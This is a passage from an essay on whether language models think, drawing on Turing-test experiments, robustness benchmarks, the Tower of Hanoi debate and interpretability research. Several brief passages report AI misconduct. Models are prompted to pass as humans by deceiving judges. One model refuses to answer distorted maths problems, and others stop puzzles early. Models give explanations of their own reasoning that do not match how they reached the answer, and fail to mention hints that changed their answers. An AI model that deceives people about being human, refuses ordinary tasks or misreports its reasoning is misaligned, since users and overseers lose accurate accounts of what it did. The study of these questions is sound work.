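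Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call one form of the fallacy "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. We seem to see a mind in text because the text resembles what minds produce, even when the resemblance is too little evidence for the abilities we attribute to the machine. Freire and colleagues don't think every such judgement is wrong, but they think language models have broken the practical link between speaking well and thinking well.

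This is a serious criticism of anyone impressed by fluency, but it is much less damaging to the language test, because a searching conversation tests functional competence too. Freire and colleagues themselves note that Turing's game isn't a test of language in a narrow sense, since typed language is only the questioner's means of probing many abilities. Turing's imagined examiner was testing functional competence with the question about "a winter's day", and Descartes was asking for it when he required answers that fit the meaning of whatever people say.

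The distinction does help show which parts of a conversation are evidence of thought. Grammatical sentences used to be fairly good evidence, because only people produced them at length. Now an unthinking machine could produce them about as easily as a thinking machine, if any exist, so they are hardly evidence at all. A correct answer to a question that requires working something out is still evidence of thought, to the extent that an unthinking machine would probably get it wrong. An examiner should therefore ignore fluency and ask more questions like the one about the eggs.

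Models have also improved a great deal at the tasks on which Mahowald and colleagues described them as weak. They can now learn the rules of unfamiliar games and write working programs. This doesn't show that the distinction was mistaken, because much of the improvement came from further training on problems with checkable answers and from tools such as program interpreters, which is roughly what Mahowald and colleagues said functional competence might require. But pointing to failures of reasoning is no longer enough to support the charge that models have language without thought.

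The remaining argument, from the brain, may not apply to machines. Evolution and childhood shape human language areas, but a language model has neither. It learned grammar, geography and arithmetic together, as training adjusted one set of numbers to predict text. Its reasoning might use the same parts as its grammar without being any less like reasoning. *Large Language Models* (2023) sensibly argues that the distinction between formal and functional competence is useful whether or not one accepts its basis in neuroscience.

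Researchers have begun to look inside the models for a similar division. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed the neuroscientists' method, comparing a model's activity on sentences with its activity on strings of made-up words. Switching off the units that responded more to sentences badly damaged the model's language, while switching off randomly chosen units didn't. They also found units specialised for reasoning in some models, but the models differed a good deal.

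*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) searched for the smallest parts of a network that could do a given task on their own. The parts for grammatical tasks overlapped little with the parts for functional ones. But the parts for different grammatical tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language system like the one in the brain. Even so, a part that could do one grammatical task tended to do better at another grammatical task than at a functional one, which suggests that the models make some division between the two. The division is too loose for an examiner to tell, by looking inside a model, which answers came from reasoning and which from knowledge of how sentences usually go.

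## What have conversation tests with human judges found?

Judges in Turing tests have mostly made small talk and looked at spelling, though an examiner looking for thought should ignore fluency and ask questions that require reasoning. In the best-known recent experiment, judges picked one machine as the human far more often than the actual human.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

People credited programs with minds long before programs could hold a conversation. Weizenbaum found in 1966 that many people who typed to ELIZA, his keyword-matching program that played a psychiatrist, thought it understood them. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1972 doctors had trouble telling transcripts of conversations with people from transcripts of conversations with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient.

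The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, began in 1991. At first each juror could discuss only one topic, which the other party chose. The contest later offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that convinced half the jury that it was human. The organisers also made the top prize harder to win, because some entrants were getting better at the contest without showing any capacity for thought. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) notes that the contest ended without the organisers judging that any program had passed.

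In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33 per cent of its judges in five-minute chats. The organisers based the pass mark on Turing's forecast that judges would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly. Goostman claimed to be a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge.

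Language models did better, but at first not as well as people. In an online game described in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a stranger and then guessed whether it was a person or a model playing a character. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when the stranger was a model. In 2023, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran a similar two-player game. Their best version of GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for people. ELIZA did better than every version of GPT-3.5 they tried, apparently because some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

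### A machine that beat the humans

Jones and Bergen then ran the game with three players, as Turing had described it. They released the results in 2025, and *PNAS* published them in May 2026. Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person, how confident they were, and why. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students took part in one experiment and 158 people recruited online took part in another.

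If judges can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. The LLaMa figure is close enough to half to be due to chance. They picked ELIZA in 23 per cent and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 21 per cent.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games. If they had been guessing, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so they noticed some difference between the two players but, more often than not, mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Losing nearly three-quarters of the games doesn't show that the human players were any less capable of thought.

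The researchers had instructed both of the successful models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they told the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, success rates fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa, so judges were right 64 and 62 per cent of the time. That would have satisfied Turing's forecast for the year 2000, but the models didn't pass, because judges still did better than chance.

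Most judges asked about the other players' day, opinions and feelings. They tended to take small typing errors, ignorance of a subject and informality as signs that a player was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says these aren't the kinds of problem-solving intelligence Turing was probably imagining, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

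Proudfoot had expected the three-player game to keep judges careful, but ELIZA's score suggests that it does so only partly. Nearly a quarter of the judges who met ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, decided that it was the human and the real person was the machine, although some of them may have been comparing it with an unusually dull person.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), looked more closely at how judges decide. They ran 616 two-player games and had 50 other students read the transcripts. One judge was completely certain that a human player was an AI, partly because the judge believed nobody brings chips and guacamole to Friendsgiving. Another was completely certain that GPT-4o was a person because it used texting language such as "hbu" and "prob". The judges who had asked the questions were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent, a difference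 small enough to be due to chance.

This is some evidence against the idea that an oral examination is powerful because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer. The judges had that freedom but made little use of it. GPT-4o also did much better here than in the three-player game, where it scored 21 per cent. Readers took it for a person 84 per cent of the time when its instructions called for informal writing with spelling mistakes, 64 per cent when they called for sarcasm, and 30 per cent when they only asked it to pass as human.

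### Thirty-six judges out of thirty-seven

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand tested GPT-4-Turbo and got the opposite result. They wanted to follow Turing's text as closely as possible, so they also ran the game between a man and a woman, which sets the score a machine has to match. They set no time limit and kept computer science and philosophy students out of the games with the machine, because Turing had said in 1952 that the jury shouldn't be expert about machines.

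Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games, about what guessing would give. They identified the computer in 36 of 37. The researchers concluded that the model had failed, and that earlier studies had been wrong to limit the game to five minutes. Only 4 of their 74 games ended that quickly, and the games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average.

The time limit probably doesn't explain the judges' errors. In Jones and Bergen's data, the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right. They also repeated their experiment with 205 new people and fifteen-minute chats, and judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent. ELIZA's rate fell to 17 per cent.

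The instructions to the model are a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for frequent grammatical errors, but they also told it to answer "in formal language" and in no more than two sentences. Judges in other tests took formality as one sign of a machine. GPT-4-Turbo was also older than GPT-4.5. And the judges and human players all belonged to the same university, so they could test each other on local knowledge. The San Diego students, who had the same advantage, did slightly better than strangers recruited online.

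### Colloquial Finnish

Jones and Bergen wrote the character that their model played, so some of the credit for its success was theirs. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They told ChatGPT 5.2 about their experiment and asked it to suggest instructions for a model that had to pass as human. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive, and avoids "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". The researchers used its suggestion, adding only a rule that the model's answers should be about as long as the human player's.

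They expected the model to fail because there is much less Finnish than English for a model to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. But in 36 games without a time limit, lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right at the end, 16 were wrong and 3 couldn't decide.

The judges had to give a reason after every question, and these reasons show where they went wrong. One judge asked both players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One player said not to worry so much about what other people think, and to do the things you like even if they are a bit embarrassing. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning eighteen. The judge chose the first answer as human because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, but the model had written it. Judges explicitly relied on colloquial language in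 23 assessments, and only 2 of these were right. Those who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better.

Segersven and Henttonen say that the model passed, meaning that the judges' success didn't differ significantly from chance. This standard is rather easy to meet in a small study. Even judges who could pick out the machine 60 per cent of the time would get 17 or fewer of 33 decisions right about one time in five. The finding about colloquial language is firmer, because 2 out of 23 is far from what guessing would usually produce.

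### Judging single answers

The study with the widest range of tasks, three in language and three in vision, is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The number of tests is so large because most were very short. A judge saw one picture caption, one word association, one completed conversation, or one answer to a visual task such as naming the main colour in a photograph, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

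The manuscript *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges recognised human conversation as human 66 per cent of the time and machine conversation as machine 47 per cent of the time. The average is about 57 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The average was the same for image captions and 53 per cent for word associations.

In live questioning, by contrast, judges who could ask a person and GPT-3.5 whatever they liked, side by side, identified the machine every time. It sometimes revealed that it was an AI when refusing a question. The researchers then tested a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards turned off, and 28 judges made some mistakes, although they did better the longer they talked.

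The results of these live tests and the study by Rathi and colleagues seem to conflict on whether judges do better when they ask the questions themselves. But judges in the live tests could compare the machine with a person, and GPT-3.5 was easy to detect. *Judging the Judges* makes a cleaner comparison because both groups judged the same conversations.

The study also found that a model's skill at a task is almost unrelated to its ability to pass as a person. For example, if most people mistake a half-hidden dog in a photograph for a wolf, a model that correctly says "dog" looks less human than one that says "wolf".

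### What did the persona change?

GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent when prompted to play an introverted young person and 36 per cent when given no character to play. The trained network, with whatever capacity for thought it had, was the same in both cases, so the score doesn't measure that capacity.

Judges picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as the human about equally often, even though GPT-4o could translate, write programs and explain physics, while ELIZA could only turn a few keywords into questions.

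So the score depends heavily, but not entirely, on style. Telling ELIZA to be an introvert couldn't raise its score to 73 per cent, because ELIZA can't follow instructions. GPT-4.5 could play a person from a description and keep it up while competing against a real person and answering whatever a stranger chose to ask. That ability is evidence of thinking to the extent that it is more likely in a machine that thinks than in one that doesn't.

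Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone starts by giving GPT-4.5 a one in five chance of being a thinker, or odds of 1 to 4. A thinking machine with its training might play the part successfully 90 per cent of the time. An unthinking one might do so 60 per cent of the time if it had read a huge number of casual messages, since those messages contain small talk. The result is then one and a half times as likely if the machine thinks, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent. Anyone who believes that no unthinking machine could get through five minutes of small talk will put the second figure much lower and become much more confident that GPT-4.5 thinks, but that belief needs support from outside the test.

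### Con artists and seagulls

Hayes and Ford complained in 1995 that the game sets researchers the wrong goal. They argued that a machine does well by hiding whatever it does better than people and by copying human failings, and that its success depends on judges who are easily fooled. Recent experiments support both points. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and the models won by making typing errors and not knowing things. In the Finnish study, the instructions ChatGPT wrote for itself mostly listed ways to seem less capable.

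One can reply that lying well takes thought. To pass as a student, a model has to keep its invented life consistent and predict what a stranger will believe. Bergen suspected that models could act human but couldn't work out for themselves what that required. The Finnish study is evidence against this, at least for a later model, because ChatGPT 5.2 did work it out. The instructions it wrote, which anyone can read, are evidence of something like planning, and the judges' votes add little to that evidence.

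The reply also doesn't address the case of a machine that thinks but won't or can't pretend to be human. People fail such games as well. Sociologists have used the same format to test whether members of one group can pass as members of another, and Segersven and Henttonen report that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty shows that the game tests membership of a particular group, and nobody would take it as a sign that they couldn't think.

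French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, made this point with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's philosophers can't define flight, so they agree to count a machine as flying only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. The test rules out pebbles and soap bubbles, but also helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, which do fly. French thought that anything that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but that only something that had lived a human life could pass.

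French's argument relies on questions that draw on people's unconscious associations. The best-known examples use the names "Flugly" and "Flugblogs". Others use ordinary words, asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how good purses or pens are as weapons, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French thought people might give dry leaves about a 4 as hiding places, because children hide in piles of them, though no definition of a leaf mentions this. The day before the game, the questioner asks a sample of people fifty or a hundred such questions. During the game she asks both players the same questions and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average.

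Peter Turney argued in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a machine could learn these associations from text using simple statistics. His program counted how often words occurred near one another on 350 million web pages, and it gave human-looking answers to some of French's questions. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed on simple questions of the same type because it ignored context and how the things named were related. The rejoinder also argued that a clever questioner would still expose a program that could answer many such questions.

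Language models do take account of context, and they have come much closer to human answers than Turney's program did. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Sean Trott had GPT-4 rate English words on several scales, including how much a word sounds like what it means, which is similar to asking about "Flugly". Its ratings agreed with the human averages, sometimes about as well as one person's ratings agree with another's, though they also differed systematically. Similarly, human judges in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study could barely tell people's word associations from machines', but a simple program trained on examples of both did far better.

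That program is more like French's questioner than the human judges are, since it too compares answers with a large sample. So French seems to have been wrong that a machine without a human life could get nowhere with such questions, but he may still be right that a patient enough comparison would reveal it as a machine. The models' success with ordinary judges doesn't settle this, because those judges weren't asking his questions. Models also seem to fall short on topics where having a body matters. In Segersven and Ilkka Arminen's test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

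If a model does fail French's questions, it fails because it lacks experiences such as hiding in a pile of leaves. A person who grew up in a desert might also give leaves a low score as a hiding place.

### Built to pass

A machine designed to win the imitation game gives weaker evidence of thought than one that wins without special preparation, just as Dennett's test for great cities stops working once a town hires an orchestra only to pass it. Goostman and the Loebner entrants were plainly designed to win. Their makers chose the characters, wrote the jokes and anticipated the questions, so a good performance mainly reflected the makers' ingenuity.

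It is harder to say how far language models were prepared for the test. Nobody trained GPT-4.5 to win Turing's game, and a short set of instructions is little preparation compared with years of writing replies by hand. But the model was first trained to predict text that people had written, which gave it far more practice at imitating people than any earlier contestant had. Later training taught it to be a polite assistant that admits to being an AI. That probably explains much of the gap between 36 per cent without the persona and 73 per cent with it, since the model could already write like a young person online and needed the persona only to stop it writing like an assistant.

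This makes passing the game less impressive than it would be in a machine that had learned to talk some other way. It matters less for abilities that imitation alone wouldn't obviously produce, such as solving a problem nobody has written about.

### Longer games and better questions

The evidence is mixed for the usual suggestion that longer conversations would make the test harder. Judges caught Llama 3 more often as their conversations went on, but Jones and Bergen's judges still couldn't reliably identify the machine when given fifteen minutes instead of five, and the Finnish judges were at chance after at least half an hour. More time helps only if judges use it to ask revealing questions, and small talk is unlikely to produce them.

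Expert questioners should do better, and there is some evidence that they do. In Zhang and colleagues' language tests, 33 people who work on AI were better than other judges at recognising machine answers, though no better at recognising human ones. Rathi and colleagues found that students who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than other students, but saying you know a subject is weaker evidence of expertise than working in it.

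Expertise has a drawback, however, if the aim is to find out whether a machine thinks. An expert can identify a machine by asking about advanced chemistry or physics, because the machine handles the jargon easily and most people don't. This works for telling machines from people, but it counts the machine's knowledge against it. A judge testing for thought would ask the same question and check only whether the answer was right.

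## Do language models think, or only find regularities in text?

Critics of language models say that a machine could get the right answers without thinking. They argue that it has only learned which outputs usually go with which inputs, as people used to say of chess programs and image classifiers. On this view, a language model relies on which words tend to appear together, much as a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the photos.

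The charge that language models only find regularities in text starts from how they are trained. A model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because that is what people have usually written. If they had written "Sydney" just as often, it would have learned to score the two equally. Rapaport describes a language model, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete". The best-known name for the charge dates from 2021, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means involving chance), which strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". If that is all a model does, its good conversation is evidence about the people who wrote the training text, not about the machine.

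Freire and colleagues point out that people often misread the "stochastic parrot" metaphor as denying that a model has any internal structure. Bender and her colleagues meant that training on text doesn't give a machine the connection to meaning that human speakers have, and the octopus story makes the same point. But many people do believe that a model contains only statistics about words, and researchers can test that claim.

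The usual reply is that "predicting the next word" describes what a model is trained to do and leaves open how it does it. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the name, you would have to follow the alibis and motives through the whole book. More generally, people write about the world, so a good model of the world helps to predict what they write.

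This shows that understanding would help with prediction, but not that training produces it. Most words are much easier to predict than the murderer's name, and a network can do well on them by using simple regularities. The reply is stronger for today's models, because their further training rewards right answers to mathematical and programming problems, regardless of what people would probably have written, though a network could learn shortcuts to right answers too.

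### Explaining a rhyme and failing to make one

If a model has only learned what people say about a concept, it might define the concept accurately and still be unable to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes cases like this. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. Asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. Asked whether its word rhymed, it said no. The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

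This explanation bears on Turing's oral examination. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly, so a correct definition is good evidence that the person can write one. If machines misunderstand in ways that no person does, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they can write a haiku.

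To see how common this was, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example of its own, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models misjudged examples about 27 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the time at producing examples and 40 per cent at editing them.

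The study has no comparable figures for people. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and a failed rhyme is a convincing one. But many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then miss it in a story. For the psychological concepts, the models had to agree with experts' opinions of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Some of the 27 per cent may therefore be mistakes that people would also make.

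A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which is hard to reconcile with a stable idea of the concept. However, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was still poor at applying concepts, and worse at editing than the related model that answers immediately. Reasoning at length seems to have made its concepts consistent but not correct. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date.

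### Changing the numbers

Another way to test whether a model is reasoning or repeating patterns is to change a question slightly. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, took 100 arithmetic word problems from a standard school-level collection and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores dropped, more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't lowered scores even more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Asked for the total, some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190.

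*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 20 of the original 25 models. Only 8 did significantly worse on the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which make the arithmetic harder for a model whether or not it has seen the problem before. Adjusting for number size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. The paper didn't re-examine the irrelevant clauses, which were the more telling result because a person has to understand something about the question to notice that small kiwis are still kiwis.

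*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, distorted in 13 ways. One distortion spelled every word backwards, and another alternated the words of two problems and asked for the answer to one. Each prompt included exact instructions for undoing the distortion. Scores fell by 3 per cent on average for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54 per cent for some models with publicly available weights. Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly, mostly because it refused to answer. A model that could only match a question to similar-looking questions would do very badly on this test, because almost nobody writes competition problems in these distorted forms.

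Yet ordinary typos still reduce models' accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to keyboard typos when it reasoned before answering, about 15 percentage points on average. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 99 per cent at predicting what short programs would do, and about a fifth less when the researchers altered the inputs. Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed. A person who can solve a competition problem from scrambled text would not normally stumble over typos. The models' abilities are therefore distributed differently from ours, and it is risky to infer one ability from another. But predicting text as such can't explain a weakness that one leading model has and another lacks.

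### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers also tried making problems longer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take 7 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number, so ten take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so someone who understood it could solve the puzzle at any size.

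In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that reason before answering, 25 times at each size. The models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none above a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks. They also reasoned less as the puzzles neared that size. They did no better when the question included the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth move with twelve disks. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that generalises.

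The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen says the model Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen showed that another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the models had been marked wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, he asked for a short program that prints the moves instead of a list of the moves. Several models managed this for 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves, though he ran only a few trials. He first argued that the models had run out of room for their answers, but later conceded that most started failing well before that point. His revised explanation is that they choose to stop, and some did write that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

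A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models solved river-crossing puzzles with over 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the collapse. A solver that knows the method perfectly but slips on one move in a hundred will finish five disks (31 moves) about 73 per cent of the time, eight disks (255 moves) about 8 per cent of the time, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Its score collapses, though its reasoning is no worse at ten disks than at five. Giving it the method wouldn't help, because it already knows it. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* when they argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually and that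 a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. They report drops of often more than 50 per cent on nine kinds of puzzle, for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but a careful solver who occasionally slips would show the same drops.

A constant rate of slips doesn't fit real results exactly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in how a network picks out the earlier symbols it needs build up as the task gets longer, and that a mistake appears when the total crosses a threshold. In their formula the accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise level, *r*, and the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such ways it simplifies to

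accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

With a noise level of 0.0001, for example, a model would be right 98 per cent of the time on a task of length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. The formula mostly fitted well across eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely on one version of a task. One of the two researchers works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the models. If they are right, the collapse is caused by noise and is only weak evidence about whether the model has the right method.

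Noise can also be corrected by voting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a fresh copy of a model for every move and asked it repeatedly until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes. If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a million, and a lead of four leaves about one in a hundred million. But people had worked out how to divide the task, so the result shows that models can follow a method reliably but doesn't show that they can find one.

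People solve long problems in much the same way, by writing things down and checking them, and a mathematician without paper would fail on them too. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that leading models still collapsed on deep logical problems when they had to work alone, but held up much better when they could write and run programs. The unevenness of the failures is what remains of Apple's case, especially that a model failed before the fiftieth move of one puzzle after getting past the hundredth move of a smaller one. Slips or noise would not obviously produce that pattern.

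### Looking inside

Test scores can't establish how a model reaches its answers, which matters if psychologism is true. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello. The records listed only the moves, with no description of the board. After training, the network's predicted moves were almost always legal. A system that had only learned which moves tend to follow which might also manage this, so the researchers trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. It got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 26 per cent when reading an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board position, the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal in that position.

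The last step matters because, as with the chess network, finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Freire and colleagues rightly raise this objection to much of the research on what language models represent.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, applied a similar approach to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a stand-in for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret, many of which each respond to one recognisable thing. They used it to trace which parts led to an answer, then tested these findings by changing the activity of the real model.

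In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that activity representing Dallas led to activity representing Texas, which combined with the idea of a capital to give Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with California's, the answer became Sacramento, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". More direct associations operated alongside these two steps, so the model was also partly doing what the critics describe.

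In another test, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written the first word of its line. They had set out to show that the model wrote most of the line before looking for a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. Although the model still produced one word at a time, it chose the earlier words to suit the last.

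Anthropic's third example is more awkward for defenders of the models. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one route, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, the method schoolbooks teach. Its explanation came from what people say about addition, much as the parrot charge would predict, but it had found the answer by a method that schoolbooks don't describe.

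A model may have used a method even if it describes that method inaccurately. People misdescribe their own reasoning too, as they do with Wason's cards. But these inaccuracies make asking a machine to explain itself a less reliable test of whether it thinks, and that test was part of the appeal of the oral examination. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Later that year Lindsey inserted the activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about one time in five. This is a poor rate, but the insertion leaves no trace in the text the model reads, so a system that only finds regularities in text should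 not have been able to do it at all.

These findings come mainly from a company describing its own products, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other researchers have found less order inside networks. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, such as an answer falling in a certain range. Keyon Vafa, one of the Potemkin researchers, and colleagues trained a network on New York taxi journeys. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67, because it hadn't learned the city well enough to find a way round.

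The evidence as a whole shows that these networks contain more than statistics about which words follow which. Some of them represent what the text is about and use that representation to select words. These representations vary greatly in completeness, and a network can score nearly perfectly without having a good one.

### Remembering and working out

The simplest way to produce text without thinking is to repeat memorised passages, and language models do this with some of their training text. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of passages from that text and checked whether they continued word for word. A model with six billion adjustable numbers could reproduce at least 1 per cent of its training text.

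Memorization can inflate test scores. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on a mathematics competition's 2025 exam than on its 2024 exam, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. The most likely reason is that the 2024 questions, or discussions of them, were in the models' training data. The researchers suggest a similar reason for Claude's failures on small river-crossing puzzles, which they suspect are rarer on the web than the Tower of Hanoi.

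Familiarity can affect a calculation as well. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The model o1, which reasons before answering, did much better overall but still did worse on unlikely sentences. So a model's training to predict text still affects its answers even when it reasons first. Proofreaders also miss errors because they see the word they expect, though the effect would be much smaller for a person decoding letter by letter.

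A network can memorise answers first and later learn a general method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of its training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, because it had memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too. The researchers found that it now turned each number into an angle and added the angles, as you would by turning the hand of the clock. The training penalised large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did.

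A network learning addition on a 113-hour clock answered its practice sums perfectly both when it had memorized them and later, when it had learned a general method. Only new sums revealed the difference, which makes it harder to tell memory from thought from the outside. The result also shows that rewarding only right answers to known questions can produce a general method, which people who dismiss regularity-finding tend to doubt. However, clock arithmetic is much simpler than language.

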